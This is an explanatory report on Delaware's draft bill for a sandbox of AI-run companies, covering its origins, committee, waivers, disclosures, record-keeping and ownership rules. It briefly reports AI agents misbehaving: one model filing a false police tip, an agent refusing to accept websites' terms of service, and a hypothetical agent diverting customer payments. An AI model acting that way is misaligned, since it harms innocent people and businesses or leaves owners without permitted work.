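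In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported. The tip ended up as spam, so it apparently did little damage, but a more believable one could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

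Claude was not running a company at the time, so the case is weak evidence of how often an AI manager would do such a thing, but it is better evidence of how hard such mistakes are to notice. Anthropic built the model and employs people to study its behaviour, yet the police had to wait two months. The owner of a small AI-run company would probably have fewer records to examine and less idea of what to look for, whoever the law made responsible for the damage.

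### Finishing a project and running a firm

AI agents have improved at single pieces of work much faster than one would guess from Luna's accounts. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

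The manager of a firm has to decide what work is worth doing, which is where Luna did worst. A freelancer's client has already made that decision and can reject a bad result before it causes further trouble. A manager also has to keep promises made months earlier, deal with people who want to take advantage of the firm, and notice problems that nobody has pointed out. Luna could write an attendance policy, but it did not remember to apply it.

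Small error rates also add up when an agent runs a firm for months. Suppose an agent has a 99 percent chance of avoiding a serious mistake each day, independent of other days. Its chance of avoiding one for 180 days is 0.99^180, or about 16 percent. Human managers make serious mistakes too, but most firms survive them because someone usually notices and fixes the problem. An agent could run a firm for years despite occasional errors if it noticed them as reliably as people do. In the shop trials, a customer, a clerk or someone at Andon Labs often noticed first.

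On 30 November 2026 Andon Labs started 15 small businesses for the newest AI models to run, five each for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. It used Pion, a platform it had announced in September, through which an agent can run a company using email, a telephone, a browser and a bank account. Each business began with $1,000, and the rules allowed no human help, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. The businesses had to deliver products within 24 hours, offer easy refunds and sell something that a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot.

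After 77 hours, all 15 had lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 per business, because it had spent little, including $65 per business on advertising. It had made no sales. It had also refused to accept websites' terms of service, which would be a serious handicap for the manager of a real company because many suppliers require customers to accept such terms.

Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours with $1,000, so the result is weak evidence that these models cannot run a business. It is consistent, though, with a difference between completing a project and running a firm. Claude Fable 5.2 matches professionals on about two freelance projects in five, but none of its five businesses made a profit when it also had to find the customers.

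### How much of the managing did humans do?

These trials are better evidence of how an AI agent performs with human help nearby than of how it performs alone. Anthropic's staff reversed the appointment of the false chief executive, and Andon Labs reminded Luna of its own handbook. The Pion businesses ran without such help, but for only three days. Nobody has yet published a trial in which an agent ran a real business for months without a human stepping in. Such a trial would have to last long enough for rent and tax returns to fall due and for customers to complain.

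Delaware's draft bill would not necessarily require a trial that extreme, because it allows an owner to step in occasionally, much as Andon Labs did. Andon Market may therefore resemble a future AIC quite closely in how people would run it, though it is not legally one and would need the state committee's approval to join the test.

The owner of an AIC might watch its agent less closely than Andon Labs did. Andon Labs opened its shop to find out where an agent fails, so its staff had good reason to read the logs, and it could treat a loss as a research expense. Someone who formed an AIC to avoid the cost of a human manager would have less reason to read the logs. If that owner checked the business once a month, an agent like Claudius could spend most of the month directing customers' payments to an account that did not exist.

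## July 2025 to June 2026: from a resolution to a draft bill

Delaware's legislators took up the subject of AI agents in June 2025 with House Joint Resolution 7 (HJR 7), which directed the state's AI Commission to work with the Secretary of State on a regulatory sandbox for new technologies that use AI agents. A joint resolution, like a bill, needs the approval of both houses and the governor, but this one only required officials to work out a plan. The draft bill followed about eleven months later.

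### A resolution nobody voted against

Three Democrats and two Republicans sponsored HJR 7, according to *DE HJR7* (2025), an entry on the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. The main sponsor was Krista Griffith, the Democratic representative who chairs the AI Commission. The two Republicans, Jeff Spiegelman and Brian Pettyjohn, were their party's House and Senate whips.

According to Open States' *HJR 7* (2025), the resolution reached the House on 25 June and passed there the next day by 40 votes to none, with one seat vacant. All 21 senators voted for it on 30 June. Governor Matt Meyer signed it on 23 July, according to the Delaware Governor's Office's *Legislative Advisory #20* (2025).

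The sponsors had different hopes for it. In the official announcement, Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025), Griffith spoke of developing AI in ethical and transparent ways, while Stephanie Hansen, a Democratic senator, wanted to put Delaware "ahead of other states". Spiegelman hoped that a successful AI sandbox would lead to sandboxes for other industries in the state. He wanted to loosen regulation generally, which may help explain why the idea appealed to both parties.

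The unanimous votes for HJR 7 are weak evidence that the draft bill will pass. BillTrack50's summary of the resolution describes a sandbox with temporary exemptions from some legal requirements, but doesn't mention a new kind of company or any protection for its owner. A legislator could easily support a study of AI agents and still object to limited liability for the owners of a company run by one.

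HJR 7 gave the AI Commission until 2 January 2026 to send the governor and legislative leaders a written report with findings and recommendations. Meyer's office promised more, announcing that the Commission would draft "comprehensive legislation" by January 2026.

### Why company management came first

The legislature had created the AI Commission only a year earlier, in 2024, also without opposition. Spotlight Delaware (2024) reported that the commission had 23 members when it first met that July, a mix of state officials, lawmakers and outside experts. Under the Delaware Code, it can make a recommendation if most members present at a valid meeting agree. It cannot pass laws, but Griffith and Hansen sat on it and could introduce bills themselves.

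On 25 July 2025, two days after Meyer signed HJR 7, the Commission voted to develop the sandbox. Griffith told the meeting that the framework might eventually suit many sectors, according to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. Meyer's office had mentioned healthcare, biotechnology, chemicals and financial services. But the Commission wanted to begin with corporate governance, the way companies make decisions and supervise the people who run them. Griffith's reason was that Delaware is a prominent legal home for corporations. Molly DiBianca, another member, liked the idea of using "our small state in a competitive way".

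The choice also made practical sense, because states write their own company law. A Delaware sandbox could do little for a firm with a new medicine, which would still need federal approval. But by starting with management rather than a single industry such as healthcare, the Commission opened the test to nearly every industry, since an AI agent might manage a bakery, a haulage firm or a chemical plant.

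Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, the Secretary of State, told the same meeting that an AI agent could raise money or buy companies, but probably could not start an LLC, because Delaware's procedures involved various "human touches". She asked whether the state should change that, and how much more efficient businesses might become if it did. "We've realized that we have way more questions than any kind of answer," she said. She also called the project "a little scary sometimes".

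The draft bill eventually left forming companies to humans and existing companies, and dealt instead with who may manage a company afterwards. Management is the more important question because a manager may spend the company's money every day for years, while filing a certificate takes a few minutes.

Delaware planned to relax rules, while some larger states had tried to regulate AI more. In 2024, Colorado passed a law on discrimination by "high risk" AI systems, and California's legislature passed a broad AI bill, which the governor vetoed. Delaware's plan was closer to the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for light regulation and appeared in the same week as Meyer's signature.

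### From a working group to 36 pages

The Commission gave the work to a new subcommittee led by Patrick Callahan, a former technology entrepreneur. Patibanda-Sanchez formed a separate group to study how a sandbox might be structured, and reported its progress to the subcommittee. The Delaware AI Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) mentions the group but does not name its members, so it is hard to tell whose ideas went into the design.

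The annual report went to the governor and legislative leaders on 22 December 2025, eleven days before the deadline in HJR 7. It covered the sandbox in one paragraph and made no recommendations about it. According to the report, the subcommittee would turn the group's ideas into "potential draft legislation" in the coming weeks. The draft bill that became public is dated 2 June 2026, about five months later than Meyer's office had promised. The delay is not very surprising, since the bill had to set up both a state programme and a new kind of company.

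The subcommittee proposed the bill in June. Patibanda-Sanchez also discussed the plan that month at a meeting of the full Commission, although the annual report's calendar had listed meetings only for January, April, July and October.

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, practises corporate law at Richards, Layton and Finger, a firm in Wilmington, Delaware. Private lawyers normally draft the state's company law, and a committee of the state bar association has long prepared most changes to the corporation statute. This gives legislators the help of people who know how companies use the law, but those people also advise companies for a living, and a new kind of company would bring them work.

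Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that an AI agent could use an AIC to sell coding services, sign contracts, or bring and defend lawsuits. In his view, applicants would want an AIC for its liability shield.

A reporter asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could take over something as risky as a small nuclear power plant. He said "fair enough", but did not believe a company would do this in the real world. He is probably right about nuclear plants, which need a federal licence. But his answer relied on companies being cautious, and a liability shield gives them less reason to be. The state committee that admits applicants would have to turn down those whose dangers are less obvious.

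### AI agents that already do business

Callahan mainly argued that Delaware needed to act without delay. At a subcommittee meeting in June 2026, he said the investment bank Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms, so the future the subcommittee was planning for was "actually here right now". He also said that no one was clearly accountable when such agents made mistakes. He thought technology companies would carry on regardless, and that the people at risk were ordinary Delawareans and others on the opposite side of the agents' transactions.

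The Morgan Stanley example is good evidence for the first half of this argument, that AI agents are already involved in valuable transactions. It is weaker evidence for the second half, because Morgan Stanley is a large, regulated bank with plenty of money, and its customers have accounts in their own names. If an agent bought the wrong shares, the bank and its customer might argue about who should bear the loss, but an injured party would know whom to sue.

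The accountability problem is more serious when nobody can find out who is using the agent. Suppose an agent takes payment for goods through an anonymous website, never delivers them, and leaves no trace of its operator. An AIC would help the buyer because it would have a registered name and an owner on record. But forming one would be voluntary, and an operator who wanted to stay anonymous would have little reason to apply to a state committee.

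Supporters also argued that a test would give Delaware time to develop legal standards before AI-run businesses became common. This is a better reason for a sandbox than the claim that nobody is accountable now, because it holds even if existing law has not failed, as long as legislators have little experience of such companies. Spotlight Delaware reported that Patibanda-Sanchez made a similar case to the Commission, saying the reason to test the AIC was to avoid introducing it with no idea of what would follow.

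### Fees, and the fear of losing companies

Officials were open about wanting the revenue from AICs. Company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez expected AICs to pay fees as LLCs do. She told the Commission that if the test led to a permanent new kind of company, "that's really a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

The test would not make a profit, because the draft bill limits the application fee to roughly the cost of running the programme. Even a permanent AIC might add little to the budget until AICs became very common. Delaware has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses and earns an average of about $870 a year from each. At that rate, 10,000 AICs would bring in $8.7 million a year, less than half a percent of what companies pay now. A small firm with one owner would probably pay less than the average, because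 large corporations pay far more and raise the average.

Delaware has much more to lose if existing companies leave. After a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at the carmaker Tesla, Musk attacked the state's courts and moved his companies' legal homes elsewhere. Other companies left for Texas or Nevada in search of friendlier law. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s War on Delaware Spurs Bill to Hang On to Businesses* (2025) reported that Meyer had encouraged the response, a February 2025 bill to change the state's business statutes.

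Meyer said that year that with a third of Delaware's budget "on the line", any bill that helped the state's finances deserved full consideration. The budget was $6.8 billion, according to WHYY, a public broadcaster in Philadelphia. The $2 billion from incorporations and another $420 million from abandoned accounts at banks and other companies registered in the state together equaled about 36 percent of it.

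He was talking about the bill meant to keep companies from leaving, not about AI. But the same worry makes the AIC attractive, because it would give founders a reason to choose Delaware that Texas and Nevada could not yet match. This resembles the competition between states that LoPucki predicted in 2018. If another state offered a similar company without a supervising committee, Delaware would come under pressure to relax its conditions.

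### Mark Cuban's post

The billionaire investor Mark Cuban made the commercial argument more bluntly. On 27 April 2026, he wrote on X that states should let anyone incorporate a business powered by AI agents and stablecoins, digital currencies designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. He said he would charge extra for this if he were a governor. He also suggested that a state list its own incorporation agent on the marketplaces where leading AI companies offer agents. "First to market makes a killing," he added, according to a Benzinga report that JBizNews republished.

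Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to Delaware's sandbox initiative. The work that led to the bill began before Cuban's post. Meyer had signed HJR 7 nine months before the exchange, and the subcommittee had been working on the idea since the previous year. The draft appeared five weeks after the post.

The draft bill is also narrower than Cuban's proposal. He wanted anyone to be able to incorporate, while the bill would admit only existing Delaware entities that a state committee had approved. Meyer's reply is better evidence of how he wanted investors to see the initiative. Nine months earlier, his office had said it would prioritise "transparency, public trust, and thoughtful oversight".

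### Who asked for it, and why it had to wait

It is still unclear who first wanted a company run by an AI agent. Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether a large company or lobbying group had asked for the bill. In July 2025, Meyer's office said that leading West Coast technology firms, which it did not name, were eager to take part in the sandbox, and it invited interested companies to contact the Secretary of State. A year later, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez disclosed that Nay's company, Norm Ai, was leading a public-private partnership to develop the framework, but they did not say when the company became involved.

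The state has not filled these gaps. WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, published on 30 September 2026, reported that Delaware's Department of State declined to answer questions about the proposal. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* reported that James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, requested documents from Meyer on 26 October. Those documents may provide more detail.

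Cyndie Romer, a sponsor of HJR 7 who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware in June that the General Assembly would not consider the bill before its 2027 session. She did not give a reason, but timing is a likely one. Delaware's regular session ends on 30 June, four weeks after the date on the draft, and 2026 was the last year of a two-year legislative term. If the bill had not passed by the end of the term, it would have lapsed and its sponsors would have had to reintroduce it.

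Both houses had passed HJR 7 within five days, but the draft bill was 36 pages long and, because it included a new tax, needed votes from at least 25 of the 41 representatives and 13 of the 21 senators. The draft's heading still names the 2025–2026 General Assembly, which may mean that its drafters once hoped to introduce it in that session, or only that they used the current form. WHYY reported that legislators would probably take it up when they returned in January 2027. Some of the members who voted for HJR 7 may no longer be there after the November 2026 elections.

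## June 2026: how a company would enter, run and leave the test

Suppose the owner of the bakery wants an AI agent to run a wholesale bread business through an AIC. Chapter 80 of the Delaware House of Representatives draft, which sets up the test programme, admits only entities organised under Delaware law, and its definition of "entity" excludes individuals. The owner would therefore have to form an ordinary Delaware company first, such as an LLC, which would apply and then own the AIC. This restriction applies only during the test, because Chapter 81, on the AIC itself, allows an individual to own one directly.

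Anyone can form a Delaware LLC quickly and cheaply, but a new LLC has no history for the state to check. The application form therefore asks about criminal convictions, civil judgments and official investigations involving the applicant's "key personnel" as well as the applicant itself. It does not expressly ask about a parent company, though the state could add that question.

### What the applicant must promise

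The applicant would have to describe what the AI agent would do and how the public would benefit. It would also have to describe the risks to businesses that deal with the AIC and, separately, the risks to everyone else. The bakery, for example, would have to address both the risk of delivering bad bread to a café and the risk of its van hitting a cyclist. An owner with a second idea would have to file another application and pay another fee.

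A testing plan gives estimated dates for entering and leaving the market. The applicant explains how it would wind down the test if it ended on schedule, the owner stopped it early, or the state intervened. For example, if a café had a six-month bread contract with the company and the state stopped the test in the second month, the plan should show who would deliver the bread for the rest of the contract.

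The applicant must swear that it has "the technical and operational ability to terminate" its AI agent and describe the emergency measures it would use. For an agent like Luna, these might include stopping the program, cancelling the payment card and closing the email account. These measures would not cancel an order for flour that the agent had already placed, so the plan must also cover unfinished business.

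The draft accepts the applicant's word that the shut-off works. The state could, and probably should, require a demonstration as a condition of approval. This would take little time, and an owner who had never tried to stop the agent might discover a forgotten password or a second copy of the program.

The applicant also swears to open its records to audit, report adverse events promptly and obey every law that the state has not waived. It must prove that the AIC would have enough money to pass the draft's capital test.

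### A decision in 30 days

The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary chooses, would serve as Sandbox Administrator. Within ten business days of an application's filing, the Administrator would have to check it, consult the state agencies concerned and recommend a decision. The Sandbox Committee would have 30 calendar days from the filing to approve or refuse the application. It could extend that deadline once by up to 30 days, or agree with the applicant on an extension of up to 60 days. The draft does not treat a missed deadline as approval.

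Under the draft, the committee must decide whether the applicant understands what it wants to test and has a sufficient plan to "test, monitor, assess, and terminate" it while protecting counterparties if the test fails. This is a more modest task than judging an unfamiliar AI system, for which ten business days is very little time. Luna's failure to apply its own attendance policy, for example, took months to come to light, and no application form would have revealed it.

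An applicant has to describe the risks to third parties, such as the cyclist, but that standard does not require the committee to find that the plan protects them or that the benefits outweigh the risks. The committee could still set conditions, such as insurance for the delivery van.

### Which rules the state could waive

Each applicant lists the state laws, regulations and licensing requirements it wants relief from. The committee may waive only rules on that list, and its approval order must name each rule it waives. All other laws still apply, and the committee, as a state body, has no power over federal law.

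An agency can veto a waiver of any rule that it administers or enforces. The Administrator must ask the agency, and the committee cannot grant the waiver if the agency "does not approve". Under that wording, an agency could probably also block a waiver by not answering. This is a strong safeguard, because it leaves the decision with officials who know why the rule exists. But an applicant could be admitted to the test without getting any of the waivers it wanted.

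The law firm Morrison Foerster describes a Delaware law that took effect on 23 April 2026 and bars AI agents from holding licences as nurses or physicians. A company that wanted its agent to provide medical services to clinics might ask for a waiver, but the licensing authorities could refuse. Even if they agreed, the committee could not waive criminal law, and American states generally make it a crime to practise medicine without a licence.

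Consumer protection law also stays in force, and people could still sue an approved applicant for damages. But a waiver might make some of those lawsuits harder to win, because courts often treat breaking a safety rule as proof of carelessness. If the state had waived the rule, an injured person would have to prove carelessness another way.

The waiver clause also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts the "eligible sandbox applicant", the company that owns the AIC, but does not mention the AIC itself. The AIC would do the business, so it would need the exemption. A court would probably extend the waiver to the AIC, since the waiver would otherwise achieve almost nothing, but legislators could easily fix the wording.

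Even limited waivers may attract applicants. Ahern (2025), a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, wrote that one reason firms might stay away from the European Union's AI sandboxes is that the sandboxes cannot relax legal rules.

### Ten votes, seven of them close to the governor

The Sandbox Committee would have ten voting members. Four hold their seats because of their office, though each may send a designee.

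| Voting members | Who chooses them |
|---|---|
| Secretary of State, who chairs the committee | Seat comes with the office |
| Attorney General | Seat comes with the office |
| Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court | Seat comes with the office |
| Chair of the AI Commission | Seat comes with the office |
| Two lawyers licensed in Delaware | Governor |
| Two people with experience in developing or implementing AI | Governor |
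| Two others, with no stated qualifications | Secretary of State |

Four legislators, one from each party's caucus in each house, would attend without a vote. Delaware News said in 2025 that oversight would come from leaders in the Secretary of State's office, the judiciary and the legislature, together with the governor's appointees. The draft includes all these groups, but a legislator could vote only by also holding another seat. Krista Griffith could do so as chair of the AI Commission.

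Any official action needs six of the ten votes. The governor appoints Delaware's Secretary of State, so the governor, directly or through the Secretary, would have chosen seven of the voters. Whoever appointed the other six could remove them at any time. An administration that wanted the programme to grow could therefore approve an application without the votes of the Attorney General, the Chief Justice or the AI Commission's chair. No seat is reserved for consumers or insurers, although the Attorney General's office enforces consumer protection law.

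The Chief Justice's seat on the committee is also awkward, because the Chief Justice might have to judge a case about a company the committee had admitted. The draft sends disputes over an AIC's transactions to the Court of Chancery, whose decisions can be appealed to the Supreme Court. Stepping aside from such a case would solve the immediate problem, but a judge's involvement in running the programme could still make the court look less independent. Another judge, Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery, is listed on the Delaware AI Commission's *Subcommittees* page as a member of the subcommittee that proposed the bill.

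### What the AIC must tell the businesses it deals with

Once the committee approves the bakery's application, the owner's company forms the AIC and receives a registration number. The test may last up to 24 months from the date of that number. Before it interacts with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose:

- the name, contact details and registration number of the company behind it;
- that the state has authorised the test, and that the AIC and its owner have the draft's liability protections;
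- that Delaware does not endorse or recommend what the AIC is offering;
- that the test is temporary, when it should end, and that the state may stop it sooner;
- how to complain to the Administrator or the Attorney General;
- that disputes over the transaction will go to the Court of Chancery.

The committee may require more. The warning about the end date is particularly useful because it could keep a café from signing a three-year contract with a bakery that must close in eight months. The list does not expressly include the fact that software manages the company. An AIC's name must contain "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation, but a café owner might not know what "AIC" means.

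The duty applies before any interaction, so an agent asking five flour mills for prices would first have to send the disclosures to all five. Software can do this at almost no cost, but the mills may not read the disclosures carefully.

### Could an AIC sell a loaf to a shopper?

The draft allows an AIC to test its business "only" with a counterparty, defined as an entity that transacts with the AIC. Under the draft, an entity "does not include an individual". On a literal reading, the bakery's AIC could sell bread to a supermarket or a café but not to an individual customer. Andon Market, which sells to shoppers, could not join the test in its present form.

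The restriction would affect suppliers as well as customers. The AIC could buy flour from a milling company but perhaps not eggs from a farmer who had never formed a company. It is less clear whether an AIC under test could hire anyone. An employee is an individual who has a contract with the company, so a strict reading might rule out hiring. The drafters may have meant the restriction to cover only the people who receive the AIC's goods or services.

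Some evidence suggests that Delaware's drafters intended to keep ordinary consumers out. Earlier state sandboxes, such as Arizona's for financial products, let firms serve a limited number of consumers, but the drafters chose the word "counterparty". Businesses are generally better able than consumers to read a disclosure, ask for security or absorb a loss.

The drafters may also have excluded individual customers by accident. The same definition of "entity" decides who may apply, and they may have meant only to keep individuals from applying. Other clauses suggest that consumers will be involved. The disclosures must explain how to complain about a "consumer protection matter", and the draft defines an innovation to include one that benefits "the public at large". Neither clause settles the issue, because a business may complain about deceptive practices and the public can benefit indirectly.

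The drafters have not publicly explained the exclusion. Spotlight Delaware interviewed Zeberkiewicz, but its article includes no comment from him on the exclusion. He said an AIC could do anything a company can do, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on retail sales unless he meant AICs outside the test. Callahan told the subcommittee that ordinary Delawareans were at risk from transactions with AI agents. If the literal reading is right, the test would protect them by keeping them out, so it would produce no direct evidence of how AICs treat them.

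A ban limited to direct sales would also be easy to avoid. The bakery could sell its bread to a delivery company, which would sell it to households. The households would then have no contract with the AIC and would not receive its disclosures. Legislators would protect consumers better by deciding openly whether AICs may serve them, and on what terms.

### Reports, records and failures

An AIC's owner must report failures to the Administrator and explain what it did to ensure that counterparties were not harmed. It must also report data breaches to the Administrator and the state's Consumer Protection Unit. The committee may also require periodic reports and define the "adverse events" that owners must report promptly. A definition that covered only financial losses might exclude a false accusation that an agent sent to the police.

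These duties depend on the owner noticing a problem, and even Anthropic took two months to detect and report Claude's false police tip. The Administrator can demand records at any time but has no duty to inspect them regularly.

The record-keeping rule is more demanding. The owner must keep all business records of the test for at least two years after it ends, including all of the AI agent's inputs and outputs. An investigator could use these to reconstruct why the agent bought the wrong flour, which is often impossible with a human manager. Two years may be too short, though, because the draft gives some claimants three years to sue after a public notice of an AIC's dissolution. An owner could therefore lawfully delete the evidence before the deadline for a claim.

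### How the test ends

An owner that is leaving must tell the Administrator at least 30 days before the 24 months are up. It then has 60 days after the end of the test period to wind down. If it misses the notice deadline, it must stop on the last day of the test period. If the AIC has promised something that lasts longer, such as a year of repairs for an oven it sold, the owner must keep the promise or find someone else who will.

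The Administrator can also suspend or expel an owner immediately and order the AIC's dissolution if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the owner has done something prohibited or is about to. Prohibited conduct includes crimes, deceptive practices, breaches of the draft's own rules, and business outside the AIC's statement of purpose or approved application. It also includes a very broad category, any conduct that goes against public policy or harms Delaware or its residents.

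Such broad powers make sense for software that can place thousands of orders before officials can arrange a hearing, but they leave owners with little certainty. An owner can appeal to the Sandbox Committee, but the Secretary of State chairs it, appoints two of its members, and may also be the Administrator who made the decision. The draft does not require the Secretary to stand aside.

### The report that could arrive too late

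The legislation would expire 36 months after its enactment unless the General Assembly extended it. The programme would open within six months of enactment, or sooner if the Administrator published a notice, and run for 30 months. If the governor signed the bill on 1 July 2027 and the programme opened as late as possible, the dates would be:

| Event | Time limit | Date in this example |
|---|---|---|
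| Programme opens | 6 months after enactment | 1 January 2028 |
| Last start for a full 24-month test | 24 months before the programme ends | 1 July 2028 |
| Programme ends | 30 months after opening | 1 July 2030 |
| Legislation expires | 36 months after enactment | 1 July 2030 |
| Final report due, if a test runs until the programme ends | 6 months after the last test period | 1 January 2031 |

The Sandbox Committee's final report, with its findings and recommendations, could therefore be due six months after the law requiring it had expired, when the committee would no longer have a legal basis. Opening early would not solve the problem. If a test lasted until the end of the programme, the report would be due 36 months (30 + 6) after the opening, and so at least 36 months after enactment.

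Even the first participants might finish too late for the report to be due before the law expires. In this example, a company that received its number on 1 February 2028 and used its full 24 months would finish on 1 February 2030. If it were the only participant, the report would be due by 1 August 2030, a month after the law expired. The 60-day wind-down could also continue past the expiry date for companies that finished shortly before it.

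The last regular legislative session before that expiry date would end on 30 June 2030, so legislators would probably have to decide before seeing the final report whether to extend the law or make the AIC permanent. The committee could publish the report early or issue interim reports, but the draft does not require either. Legislators could solve this problem by delaying the expiry date by a year or requiring an interim report before the last session.

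The draft also contains no special rules for AICs that still exist when the law expires. Courts would probably preserve claims that had already arisen, but a café owed a refund might first have to argue about which rules now applied to the company.

### Objection: the public could not see the records

The draft would exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act the records that applicants and participants submit to the Administrator or the Sandbox Committee, and other records of theirs that these bodies obtain. Delaware adopted the act in 1977 so that citizens could "observe the performance of public officials", a phrase from the statute quoted on the Delaware Department of Justice's *Open Government* page. Quinn wrote that the exemption raises questions about transparency and accountability. James Comer, the congressman investigating the plan, included "Lack of Transparency" in the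 title of his October news release, which Targeted News Service carried.

If the bakery's agent left nuts off an ingredients list and the AIC sold the bread to 40 cafés, the owner would have to report the failure to the state. Neither a journalist nor another café deciding whether to buy from the AIC could obtain that report with a public-records request. The exemption is hard to reconcile with Callahan's promise, quoted by GovTech, of a sandbox with "the public, involved from the start".

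Supporters can reply that firms will not describe their agents' weaknesses if rivals and criminals can read the descriptions. Ahern found that worries about confidentiality could also discourage firms from joining the EU's sandboxes. The Administrator and the committee could still share the confidential records with state and federal agencies, grand juries and the state's auditor. Supporters writing in Fortune (2026) argued that a legal form would make an agent's conduct "visible, traceable, and accountable", but under the draft only officials would be able to see much of that conduct.

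The reply justifies some secrecy but not this much. Delaware's law already exempts trade secrets, according to MuckRock, a site that helps people request public records. The wider exemption would mainly protect information that isn't a trade secret but is embarrassing or useful to the public, such as complaints and accidents. The committee's own orders may remain public, because the exemption covers participants' records, not documents the committee writes. A better rule would require the committee to publish each waiver and the number and type of failures, while withholding technical details.

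### Objection: nobody could appeal to a court

The committee's decisions to admit, refuse, suspend or expel a company would be final. The draft bars judicial review under Delaware's Administrative Procedures Act, which normally governs challenges to state agencies, and adds that these decisions are not "otherwise appealable". The committee could also make rules without following the Act's procedures, which usually include public notice and a chance to comment. Neither a refused applicant nor a rival bakery that thought the committee had unlawfully waived a food-safety rule could appeal.

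The best reply is that the test is voluntary and short. A refused applicant could still run an ordinary LLC, and a lawsuit over its application might last as long as the test itself. Courts also have little experience judging whether a plan to test an AI agent is sufficient.

Ruling out appeals works well for refusals but badly for expulsions. By the time the state dissolves an AIC, the owner may have spent a lot of money on it and signed contracts with dozens of businesses. The owner might still bring a constitutional claim, or ask a court to correct a serious legal error through an older procedure that does not count as an appeal, but neither route is certain. A fast appeal to the Court of Chancery, limited to expulsions, would still let the Administrator stop a dangerous agent at once, and a judge would decide afterwards whether the state had good reason.

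## June 2026: the AI agent as manager, and the humans still required

If the Sandbox Committee approved the bakery's application, the owner's LLC would form the AIC under Chapter 81 of the Delaware House of Representatives draft. Under this chapter, the AI agent runs the daily business, but the AIC's owner makes most decisions about the company itself, such as what business it may do and when it closes.

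### Forming the company

The future member must sign the certificate of formation, and whoever signs a filing affirms under penalty of perjury that it is accurate. The member may authorise somebody else to sign, but probably not the AI agent, because the draft treats an AI agent as a "person" only in its role as manager, and an AIC has no manager until it is formed. Software could fill in the form for a human to sign.

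The certificate's statement of purpose must be a "reasonably detailed description" of the business. Delaware corporations and LLCs can usually give their purpose as any lawful business, so a bakery company can start selling furniture without changing its papers. An AIC may do only what its stated business needs. If the statement read "baking bread and selling it wholesale to shops and cafés", the agent could lease a van but could not trade copper. Only the member may amend the statement, so the agent cannot expand its own powers. During the test, the AIC must also keep to the application that the committee approved, so amending the statement would not be enough to change the business.

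The draft bans an AIC from banking. It uses the definition in Delaware's corporation statute, where banking means taking deposits or issuing paper that circulates as money. An AIC could still lend its own money or trade shares, as far as other laws allowed. Its name may not contain "bank" or "trust".

### One owner, and no room for a second

The member may be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC, so a California company would need a Delaware subsidiary to own an AIC. A member may transfer only the whole interest, and only after amending the certificate to name the new owner. The bakery's owner could not sell a tenth of the business to an investor, but investors could buy shares in a company that owns the AIC, so any number of people might share the profits.

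An individual owner who dies, goes bankrupt or loses legal capacity immediately stops being the member, and an AIC without a member dissolves. It does not get the 90 days that an ordinary Delaware LLC has to find a new member. This rules out Bayern's plan for an ownerless company and makes direct ownership risky for a family business. An owner who wanted the bakery to outlast them would do better to hold it through an LLC.

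The draft guards less well against Bayern's other route to an ownerless company, in which two companies own each other. It bars an AIC from owning another AIC, but not from owning an LLC. The bakery's founder could form an LLC, have it form the AIC, and then transfer the LLC to the AIC. The two companies would then own each other, with no human owner. The committee could refuse or expel such a company during the test, but Chapter 81 alone might not prevent the arrangement if it became permanent law. Legislators could prevent it by requiring every AIC to have a human owner, directly or through other companies.

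### How many humans does an AIC need?

The draft requires a single member, which may be a company with thousands of shareholders, and it does not require an AIC to employ anyone. According to the headline of Cawley's TechRadar report, however, the business would need "only a single human".

At least one human must still be available. An applicant for the test must name an individual as its point of contact with the state. The member of an AIC also has a member representative, an individual who acts for it, and the draft defines an individual as "a living human being". The draft does not seem to prevent one person from filling both roles and also owning the LLC that owns the AIC. The representative need not live in Delaware, understand the software or know how to switch it off, and one individual could apparently represent hundreds of AICs.

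One human could be enough inside the business, but the arrangement would need another outside it. Every AIC needs a registered agent, a firm that receives lawsuits and official letters on a company's behalf. The firm must serve more than 50 entities that are not AICs and keep a Delaware office open during normal business hours, with a responsible individual generally present. It would forward a lawsuit to both the AIC and the member representative, so a human should learn of the case even if the software ignored it.

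Federal tax rules also require companies to name a human. To get an employer identification number, the tax number that companies use, an applicant must name a "responsible party" who owns or controls the business and directly or indirectly manages its money. The responsible party must be "a person, not an entity", according to the IRS guidance *Responsible parties and nominees*. The IRS explained when it introduced the rule that this person must also have a Social Security number or an individual taxpayer number.

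In an AIC, the software manages the money directly, but it cannot be the responsible party. The human who controls the owner would be the natural choice, because that person can replace the software. The State of Connecticut's *IRS Information* explains that applicants must disclose the "true" responsible party, so someone who only lends their name would not qualify.

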